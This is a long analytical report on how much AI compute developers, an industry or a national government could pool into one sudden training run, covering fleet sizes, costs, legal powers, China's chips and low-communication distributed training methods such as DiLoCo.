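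The factor of 6.7 is how much a developer could enlarge its own runs. The factor of 12 instead compares what OpenAI could have trained with the largest known run in the world, xAI's Grok 4. xAI had a much smaller fleet, about 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so it could have repeated Grok 4 at only about four times the size. The comparison with the record is more useful for estimating how large the world's largest run could get, which depends more on the developer with the most chips than on the record holder.

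On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e would have provided about eight times Grok 4's training compute. But Epoch AI estimates that roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 went to running Claude for cloud companies' customers, and Anthropic may be unable to redirect those chips to training. Without them, it would have had a little over seven times Grok 4's training compute. OpenAI's total needs no such deduction because it probably already excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models.

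By late 2026 both the fleets and the runs had probably grown. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of the year, and concluded that their computing power was likely to grow about fourfold in 2026. For OpenAI that would mean 7 million H100e, or about 17% of the world's running chips. The largest run of late 2026 probably uses between 370,000 and 770,000 H100e, so a run on OpenAI's whole fleet could be 9 to 19 times larger, and a run on half the fleet could be 4.5 to 9.5 times larger. The low end of each projected range seems safer, because a developer with a much larger fleet may also be doing a larger run than outsiders know of.

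### Stopping other research

Research chips are the easiest to move because nobody outside the company depends on them day to day. They are also the largest group at Anthropic, which spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, about two and a half times what it spent serving paying customers.

A developer that stopped its experiments for 100 days would later have worse or slower models. It might lose about 100 days of progress, or somewhat less if its researchers used the time to design experiments and write code. That loss is hard to price. The compute alone would have cost Anthropic about $3.3 billion per 100 days at the rate of early 2026, but the company presumably expects its research to be worth more than that.

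There is some evidence that developers can't easily do without experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai are behind the leading developers and can learn from their findings, which should save them a lot of trial and error. Yet they still spent most of their research compute on something other than final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that copying others isn't enough to replace a company's own experiments.

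Experiments also make the large run less risky. Before a final run, developers do smaller "derisking" runs to test whether a method will work at a larger scale. A run ten times larger than any before it would need this preparation more than most, so a developer would have to do the experiments before redirecting the chips. Even for runs of ordinary size, Anthropic tells investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", as quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

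Some research compute is used for inference, because researchers increasingly leave programming to AI agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If OpenAI also moved the chips that run these agents to a training run, its staff would lose a tool they rely on, possibly while trying to keep the largest run in the company's history from failing.

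### Withdrawing inference

Taking chips away from customers has a more obvious cost, which is lost revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, 100 days without any customers would cost it about $18 billion. Revenue had grown 47% since the previous quarter, so a later shutdown would probably cost more.

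Anthropic would recover very little of this through savings, because it would still be paying for the chips while using them for training. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That averages about $19 billion per 100 days. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. It would save the fees it pays to companies that resell Claude, but those fees and marketing together came to only about 19% of revenue in the first half of the year.

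Anthropic could probably afford to lose $18 billion once. At the end of September it had about eight times that, $146.6 billion, in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Losing its customers for good would be worse. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Businesses that build their products on Claude could not wait 100 days for it to return, and competitors sell similar models.

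Cutting off paying customers would gain Anthropic little if it had already moved its other chips to the run. Those customers account for at most 27% of its compute, so Anthropic could put at least 73% onto a run while still serving them, provided it stopped both research and free access. Adding the rest would make the run at most 1.37 times as large. OpenAI would gain more, since about half its 2025 compute went to inference and adding that half would double the run. But that half serves around a billion people, some of them free users whom OpenAI could cut off without losing subscription revenue.

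A developer acting for commercial reasons would probably try to rent more chips before taking them from its customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion from customers and spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve them, or almost $7 of revenue for every dollar of compute. Even at several times the usual price, renting extra chips would cost less than the revenue lost by taking them from the average customer. Some customers bring in much less than the average, and a developer could free up chips by raising prices or limiting use for those customers first. Withdrawing service completely makes sense only if the developer can't rent enough chips at a reasonable price, or if it wants the larger run for reasons largely unrelated to revenue.

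### Whether any chips are idle

Idle chips would be the cheapest to redirect, but there seem to have been few of them in 2026. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It was selling shares, so it had a reason to describe demand as strong, but its spending fits the claim. In the third quarter it paid $5.0 billion for compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals, and Rijo notes that it gave this as a main reason for its operating loss. Anthropic is unlikely to have bought that compute if many of its own chips were idle.

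Market prices support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Anthropic's decision to rent a whole data centre from a direct competitor also suggests it had few better options.

The shortage could last if demand keeps growing this fast. In an analysis summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. The analysis appeared in a series that Epoch AI describes as informal, and the two rates are hard to compare directly, but the gap is wide enough that both would have to be badly wrong for supply to be keeping up.

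Even during a shortage, some chips are idle at times, because customers use AI less at night and experiments leave gaps. A surplus is also possible later. Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and it warns investors that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to support it. Full capacity from SpaceXAI is due in December 2026, and more chips should follow from Broadcom and AMD in 2027. A developer that wanted to enlarge a run suddenly could do so most easily in the weeks after such a delivery, before it had promised the new chips to anyone.

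### Shifts that developers have made

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described moving chips between inference and training. In a statement reproduced by the cloud company Atlas Cloud, it said that it used all the machines in the system for inference at peak daytime hours, then moved some to research and training when demand fell at night.

The amount of compute DeepSeek moved was small. DeepSeek put the cost of its inference at $87,072 for one day in late February, assuming a price of $2 an hour for each H800 GPU. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports the same figure. That is about 43,500 GPU-hours, or an average of 1,800 chips running all day. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the whole inference service was equivalent to about 1,800 H100e, a little over 1% of what Grok 4 needed. DeepSeek moved only part of this compute, for a few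 hours at a time.

The account shows that a developer can switch the same machines between customers and research every day, but not that the machines could join one very large run, since DeepSeek may have used them for many small jobs. Chips that return to customers each morning would also add much less to a run than chips that stay on it for 100 days. If they were free for eight hours a night, it would take three of them to do the work of one chip running all day.

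The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger, but they happened over a year and may not have involved moving any chips. Research fell from about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 to about half in 2025. Research spending still rose, from $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, because total compute spending more than doubled. OpenAI could have produced the whole change by giving most of its new chips to inference.

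Anthropic's spending shifted the other way, toward training, research and internal use. Spending on those rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while spending on serving paying customers rose 2.3-fold. Here too, new chips are enough to explain the change. But Anthropic says it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", which suggests that it can move chips between uses when it wants to. It doesn't disclose how it decides the split, or the most chips it has ever moved at once.

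## What an industry or a state could pool

At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably used more AI chips than any other developer, but it had only about 11% of the chips running worldwide. A training run on all the running chips would have been about nine times as large as a run on all of OpenAI's. A run on OpenAI's chips and all the others running in the United States would have been six to seven times as large. Companies move chips among themselves, but the best-documented transfer of 2026 involved less than 2% of the world's AI chips.

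### How large each pool is

The table compares several pools as they stood at the end of 2025, assuming each runs for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The fourth column compares them with training Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Pool | Chips (million H100e) | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple of OpenAI's pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 6.0 × 10²⁷ | 12 | 1 |
| Five leading developers | 6.1 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 42 | 3.5 |
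| All chips in the United States | 11.5 | 4.0 × 10²⁸ | 80 | 6.6 |
| All chips in the world | 16 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | 110 | 9.2 |

The second row covers the five developers that Epoch AI tracks and includes the chips that serve their users. If all five split their compute as OpenAI did in 2025 and pooled only the research half, they would have about 3 million H100e, enough for a training run 21 times the size of Grok 4's.

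Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an analysis of customs records which found that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The table's US row applies the 72% to the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. On the lower estimate of 12 million, the US pool falls to 8.6 million, or five times OpenAI's.

A chip's location does not determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that customers can use many systems remotely through cloud services. The US pool includes some chips that do work for foreign companies and leaves out chips that American companies own abroad.

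By late 2026 all these pools had grown, but the largest training run probably had too. The next table assumes that 40 million H100e were running and that the largest run used between 370,000 and 770,000 of them. Nobody has published a 2026 total for the five developers, so their row assumes they kept the 38% share they had a year earlier. That share may be too low, since OpenAI and Anthropic were growing faster than the industry.

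| Pool, late 2026 | Chips (million H100e) | FLOP in 100 days | Multiple of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 9–19 |
| Five leading developers | 15 | 5.3 × 10²⁸ | 20–41 |
| All chips in the United States | 29 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 37–78 |
| All chips in the world | 40 | 1.4 × 10²⁹ | 52–110 |

These multiples could be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calculated that the largest run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years if the trend in training runs held. If a developer had already started a run that size across several sites, pooling every chip in the United States would allow a run only about 12 times as large.

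### Renting, buying and merging

A developer that wants another company's chips can usually rent them. Anthropic did so in May 2026, when it was badly short of compute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, against the tenfold it had planned for. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, agreed to hand over all of its Colossus 1 data centre within the month. The site had over 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, which Epoch AI counts as about 300,000 H100e.

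The deal added about a quarter to the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. In 100 days, the chips at Colossus 1 could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, or twice what xAI needed for Grok 4.

SpaceX gave the terms in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which the programmer Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. The fee also covers some capacity at Colossus 2, so the price of Colossus 1 alone is unknown. If all the money were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100e-hour, roughly two to four times the $1.50 to $3 that Epoch AI used to estimate training costs in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium even after accounting for the Colossus 2 capacity.

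Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a 100-day run, Anthropic would lose the chips ten days before the end. A developer planning its largest run on a competitor's chips would want a contract without that clause.

The rental is good evidence that a large block of working chips can change users within weeks. It is weaker evidence about sudden training runs, because Anthropic rented the chips to relieve its customers' usage limits. SpaceX could also spare the site because it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2. An owner that wanted its chips for a competing run would probably refuse to rent them or charge far more.

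Cloud companies could assemble larger pools by taking back chips they rent out. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 4 million running H100e at the end of 2025, while DeepMind used about 1.6 million. In 100 days, all of Google's chips could have performed 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 28 times Grok 4's total and 2.3 times what OpenAI's chips could have done. Google would not have needed to negotiate with another owner, but it would have had to cut off cloud customers, including Anthropic, and take chips from its search and advertising businesses.

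Buying chips gives a developer firmer control than renting them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. Those chips are new, so the buyer has to wait for delivery and installation. To avoid the wait, a developer could try to buy chips already running in someone else's data centre, but it would also need the building, power supply and network.

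A merger would bring two fleets under one management. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for a run 20 times the size of Grok 4. But they rent nearly all of those chips, so the merged company would mostly acquire rental contracts. Competition authorities could also easily take more than 100 days to review the deal. SpaceX took over a large fleet when it acquired xAI, but did not combine it with another leading developer's fleet.

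### An American national project

A government might pool far more than a company could. Berg and Ho (2025) estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that a US national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times as large as the largest run they knew of, Grok 3 (4 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

Berg and Ho imagine a project, started by the US government, that takes over private companies' AI compute. It also spends as large a share of GDP on compute as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme did at its peak. At today's GDP, the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% would be about $122 billion a year, and Apollo's 0.8% would be $244 billion. They assume the project has the money and political support it needs, and ask what the supply of chips and electricity would allow.

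They first calculate what three years of spending at Apollo's level would buy:

**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP**

Here 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware, and 1.3 is the yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar. The next figure is the H100's 16-bit speed per dollar, 0.4 is utilisation, and the final 2 is the assumed speedup from training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit. Without that speedup, the result is about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, from the equivalent of 17 million H100s.

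Their other calculation extends the trend in Nvidia's sales to US companies. They value the Nvidia hardware already in the country at $99 billion after depreciation and expect companies to add an average of $230 billion a year, which together would come to about 27 million H100e. They estimate that this hardware could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the first calculation's utilisation and number format, the total would be 1.9 × 10²⁹, which is closer to their headline figure. At 16 bits it would be 9.3 × 10²⁸.

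New purchases account for only a small part of the 500-fold increase. A run the size of Grok 3 needs about 116,000 H100e for 100 days. If the United States had 72% of the world's total in mid-2025, it had roughly 6.9 million H100e running, enough for a run 60 times as large as Grok 3 over the same period. Chips added after that, through the end of 2027, contribute another factor of about four, and the 8-bit assumption contributes a factor of two. The product of these three factors is nearly 500.

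Berg and Ho also estimate that consolidation alone would make the largest run four to five times as large, or about a year ahead of schedule, if the project merged existing compute but gave the run the same fraction of it as before. This is consistent with chip counts at the end of 2025, when the five developers had 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI and the whole country had 6.6 times as many. The rest of the 60-fold increase, a factor of 12 to 15, would come from stopping nearly all other work on the chips.

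Berg and Ho mention several things that could slow the project. Experiments and smaller trial runs take time, and more chips would not remove that delay. A sudden increase in demand could raise chip prices. The government might start the project only because of a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia might then be unable to supply the hardware.

### Electricity for one site

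Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average (5.7 gigawatts). They considered only a run at a single site, because that would be the hardest to power. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the project could build enough of it at one site to power the run. It could instead expand the planned data centres at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and draw electricity from nearby power stations, which would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

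The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably much too low. It multiplies the chips' power draw by their 40% utilisation, but a chip doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed usually draws well over 40% of its maximum power. Without that multiplication, the requirement is 18.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's disclosure suggests an even higher figure. The company had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. At that rate, 27 million H100e would need 29 gigawatts, although newer chips will need less power for the same computing speed.

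The planned gas plants would cover less than half of the site's 18.5-gigawatt demand. The site would need about 18 times the power capacity of the largest that exists. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the highest capacity in November 2026 at about 1.04 gigawatts, at the Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses.

A government that only redirected existing chips could leave them in their current data centres, which already have power. It would then have to train one model across many distant sites, which is difficult for reasons other than power supply.

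### What has changed since the estimate

If 40 million H100e were running worldwide in late 2026 and 72% were in the United States, the country already had about 29 million, more than Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. Their projection counted only Nvidia hardware, and Google's chips now make up much of the difference.

Spending has also passed the level they treated as exceptional. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year, or about 3% of US GDP. That is nearly four times Apollo's peak share, though it includes buildings and spending outside the United States. Companies are already paying for a buildout on this scale, so a government no longer needs to fund one.

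A national project would also struggle to buy many more chips than companies are already buying. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the AI buildout in 2026, since new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A national project placing a huge order now would mostly take chips from other buyers. It could still consolidate existing chips, but Berg and Ho expected this to bring the largest run forward by only about a year unless the government also stopped other uses of those chips.

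### Legal powers in the United States

The most useful law for a US government that wanted to pool compute quickly is probably the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to fulfil defence contracts before other orders. If the government ordered cloud computing under the act, a cloud company would have to serve it ahead of private customers. The act also protects the company from liability for damages over orders it delays as a result.

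Governments have used such powers often. According to Berg and Ho, officials invoked the act over 100 times during the Covid pandemic, and the Manhattan Project had similar priority, known as an AAA rating. They suggest using the act to speed up orders for power equipment and to requisition electricity from existing plants. Requisitioning electricity is doubtful, because the act's power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. The government might achieve much the same through its power to allocate, but that would be easier to challenge in court.

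Taking ownership of data centres would be harder still. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress could authorise the seizure of AI chips, but the Constitution would require the government to compensate their owners.

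It is less clear how far the existing powers extend. Judges usually defer to presidents on what national defence requires, but an order for almost all of a company's computing capacity for 100 days would go well beyond a request to fill one contract first. The act's priority power also excludes employment contracts, so if the government required a developer to supply compute, the developer's engineers could still resign. The run would be unlikely to succeed without them.

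The government's steps so far have been much more modest. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude. The order concerned information and the threat concerned access to models, so neither would have moved chips from one training run to another.

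Proposals for a larger state role have come mainly from advisers. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. The Department of Energy also compared AI to the Manhattan Project several times in 2025. In May 2026 CNAS argued that the shortage gave the United States more reason to put every chip to its most valuable use. It also recommended more money for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. The extra money would let the government direct some compute without taking it from anyone.

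### China's chips

China has far fewer chips to pool. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud owners. That comes to about 1 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold.

This total leaves out chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls, which Epoch AI estimates at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median brings China's total to about 1.7 million H100e, or 8–9% of the chips sold, which is close to the 10% from customs records. The range is wide because the evidence of smuggling is indirect. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The Federal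 Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

If China had 10% of the running stock, it had 1.6 million H100e, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone. If the Chinese government had pooled all of them for 100 days, they could have performed about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 11 times Grok 4's total.

Even that comparison probably makes China look stronger than it is. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' specified speeds. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Chinese sites can also be small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*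 (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e, about 7% as much as Colossus 2. About 20 sites of that size would hold 1.6 million H100e.

Chinese companies can add to their compute by renting chips abroad, which US export rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. These chips would be of little use to a sudden national project because they are outside China's territory and the United States could change the rules once it noticed the project.

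China may be better placed than the United States to coordinate the chips it has. *"Experts" wrong again*, a blog post by the commentator Walmsley, describes a state programme that built eight national computing hubs and ten clusters, with a National Data Administration to link them. Introl's *China Activates 1,243-Mile AI Computing Network* reports that a separate network, opened in December 2025, reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That claim comes from a vendor's blog, and a fast network wouldn't by itself make Huawei and Nvidia chips work well on the same model. Most of the owners are companies, so the government would have to make them give up their chips, though it probably faces fewer legal obstacles than a US president would.

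Imports could enlarge China's pool much faster than its own factories can. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 3 million H200s would more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exports of that size in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028, according to Epoch AI.

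### Whether a government would do it

Berg and Ho do not predict a national project, and there are good reasons to think the United States won't attempt one on the scale they describe. One is the cost to everyone who uses the chips. Renting the country's 29 million H100e for 100 days would cost about $100–210 billion, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. That is a low estimate of the damage, because rental prices rose in 2026 and many businesses would lose more from the interruption than the chips cost to rent.

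The government may also be able to get most of what it wants without taking over the chips. It can buy access to the best models, help developers protect them from theft and ask for a say in how they are released. Private companies are already enlarging their training runs quickly, so a government that wanted a more capable model could wait for the next one.

The case for a project would be stronger if the government believed that a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could create that fear while cutting off new chips. Most chips already installed would still work, and the government would have more reason to pool them because it could no longer rely on buying new ones. The loss of supply might hurt China more, as Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the US economy to semiconductor supply disruptions.

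Berg and Ho still think it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility, given past national projects and the interest officials have shown. A smaller arrangement seems more likely than one that takes every chip in the country. For example, if Google wanted the government's business, a contract could commit a large part of Google's compute to one run without a new law or an order under the Defense Production Act.

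## Whether the redirected chips could work on one run

Extra chips enlarge a training run only if they can work on the same model as the rest. A leading developer could probably use 40–85% of its chips effectively on one run. The range for all the chips in the United States is lower, at 10–60%, because they are spread over far more sites and come from several manufacturers. Nobody has reported a run on either scale, so both ranges are based on calculation and much smaller experiments.

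### How chips train one model together

The usual way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes as training several copies of a model at once (2025). With several data centres, one step goes like this:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site processes its own part of the batch, the text that the model works through before its parameters change.
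3. From that text the site calculates a gradient, which has one number for each parameter and indicates how to change it.
4. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every site applies the same average to its copy, so the copies are identical again.

Step 4 is the difficult one over long distances, because it happens in every training step and the gradient is as large as the model. A model with one trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has 2 terabytes of gradients, or 16 terabits. Sending them over a link of 1 terabit per second (Tbps) takes at least 16 seconds.

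How much 16 seconds matters depends on how long each training step takes. If the trillion-parameter run used as much compute as Grok 4, it would process about 83 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* extrapolates from work by Bergsma and colleagues (2025) to estimate that the largest useful batch for a dataset of 2,000 trillion tokens is 1.1 billion tokens. It assumes that this maximum grows with the square root of the dataset's size, so 83 trillion tokens would allow batches of about 220 million. The run would then need about 370,000 steps, or one every 23 seconds to finish in 100 days.

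Waiting 16 seconds after each of those steps would make the run 70% longer. Software can shorten the wait by sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others. Without this overlap, a link would need about 14 Tbps to lengthen the run by only 5%.

A larger run needs more bandwidth. Suppose its compute grows tenfold, split evenly between parameters and data, so that each grows 3.2-fold. The gradients also become 3.2 times as large. The useful batch grows only 1.8-fold, so the run needs 1.8 times as many steps to get through the data in the same 100 days. Each step can then last only 13 seconds, and keeping the delay to 5% takes about 77 Tbps.

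### Fast links between sites

A company can build links that fast. Epoch AI worked out a plan for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of new fibre. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs, or 9.3 million H100e, a third more than OpenAI may have in late 2026. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, completing one training step every 4.8 seconds.

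Distance is a minor obstacle in this plan, because a signal would cross the whole network in only 24 milliseconds. Bandwidth is a larger obstacle, since neighbouring sites would need links of 6,000 Tbps, or 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. With those links, each exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, and all the exchanges together would lengthen the run by less than 5%. The network would cost around $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

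A sudden reallocation needs fibre that is already in place. Epoch AI's plan requires construction permits from several states, and it locates each data centre where the network can reach it. Chips that companies installed for other purposes may have much slower connections.

Some developers have fast links between data centres. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. The United States also has a lot of unused "dark" fibre that cloud companies could take over.

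A larger pool of chips would be spread over many more sites. OpenAI's projected 7 million H100e would fill at least seven sites as large as Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, or about 0.5% each on average. At that average, the 72% of the world's compute in the United States would be spread over about 140 sites. Many of the chips outside Epoch AI's list are probably at smaller sites.

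### Synchronising less often

If the links are slow, the sites can exchange results less often. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. It then compares its parameters with those it started from, and the system averages these differences over all M sites:

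**average change = (1/M) × sum over the sites of (starting parameters − parameters after H steps)**

A second training algorithm, the outer optimiser, treats the average change as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model. Every site then continues training from the updated model. The sites communicate once every H steps, so they send 1/H as much data in total as they would if they communicated at every step.

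Later versions reduced the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and sends one fragment at a time while training continues. It also rounds the numbers it sends to 4 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the combined reduction at about 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism.

These changes make an ordinary connection fast enough for the trillion-parameter run. At 4 bits per parameter, each site must send 4 terabits, which takes about 13 minutes at 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). If the sites synchronise every 100 steps, they have 38 minutes to send the data. Even the run with ten times as much compute would need only about 10 Gbps.

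The method produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute. The copies drift apart while they train separately, so an average of their changes improves the model less than a gradient from the whole batch would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's central limitation.

The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from results that Charles and colleagues published in 2025 that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase loses a third of what remains, a run across 30 sites would have about half the effective compute of the same chips at one site, and a run across 100 sites would have about 40%. That extrapolation is crude, and some newer experiments found almost no loss with eight groups of chips.

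### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Newer work from Google, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), removes the requirement that all the groups synchronise at the same moment. A central program collects parameters from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data. If a group fails or falls behind, the others keep training.

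Researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with the chips split into eight separate groups. The ordinary model averaged 70.1% on text benchmarks and 58.7% on benchmarks with images, while the model trained in separate groups averaged 69.8% and 58.8%. Models of up to 9 billion parameters trained in separate groups also matched ordinarily trained ones, though on much less data.

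Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model on chips in four regions of the United States, linked at only 2–5 Gbps. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation. He considers 2–5 Gbps achievable over existing connections between data centres. If so, a sudden reallocation would not require new fibre.

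Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes a paper on DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo that trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, over a 1 Gbps network. Its developers claim a 357-fold speed-up over ordinary synchronisation with "negligible degradation". The speed-up is so large because ordinary synchronisation is impractically slow on such a network, so it is little evidence of how the method compares with training in one data centre.

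Smaller companies have trained models on machines scattered across the internet. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines that synchronised every 100 steps. Each time, the machines trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as another model of the time trained with a similar amount of compute.

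| Experiment | Parameters | Sites or groups | Connection | Result against ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Machines across the internet | Internet | Similar to a model with similar compute |
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | Decentralised clusters | 1 Gbps | "Negligible" loss, according to its developers |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 5 billion | 8 groups | Exchanges in the background | 69.8% against 70.1% on text |
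| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 Gbps | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation on such links |

All of these runs are tiny by frontier standards. Epoch AI put the largest pretraining runs over the internet at no more than 6 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2025, or about 1/800 of Grok 4. Google's comparison with the 5-billion-parameter model took only about 3 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run of late 2026 is probably three to five times the size of Grok 4. The gap seems to be closing, since runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. Even if that growth continued, Epoch AI expected them to need five and a half years to catch up with the frontier.

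The gap is less worrying for a developer with fast links between its own data centres, because it can use ordinary data parallelism. There is also no known reason why DiLoCo should stop working in larger models, and Douillard and colleagues find that its results get closer to those of ordinary training as models grow. But a developer that relied on DiLoCo for a record run would still be extrapolating by a factor of thousands.

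One of Google's smaller experiments resembles a sudden reallocation of chips. The researchers began training a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and added up to 12 more groups for parts of the run, keeping the total compute the same. Half of that compute was done while the extra chips were present. When they added all 12 groups, training took 62% of the original time, which is what perfect use of the extra chips would give. Conventional training with the same additions took 80%. The model's benchmark scores hardly changed in either case.

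### Failures in very large runs

Independent groups also help with chip failures, which are a problem even within one site. In a fully synchronised run, one failed chip can stop all the others. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds.

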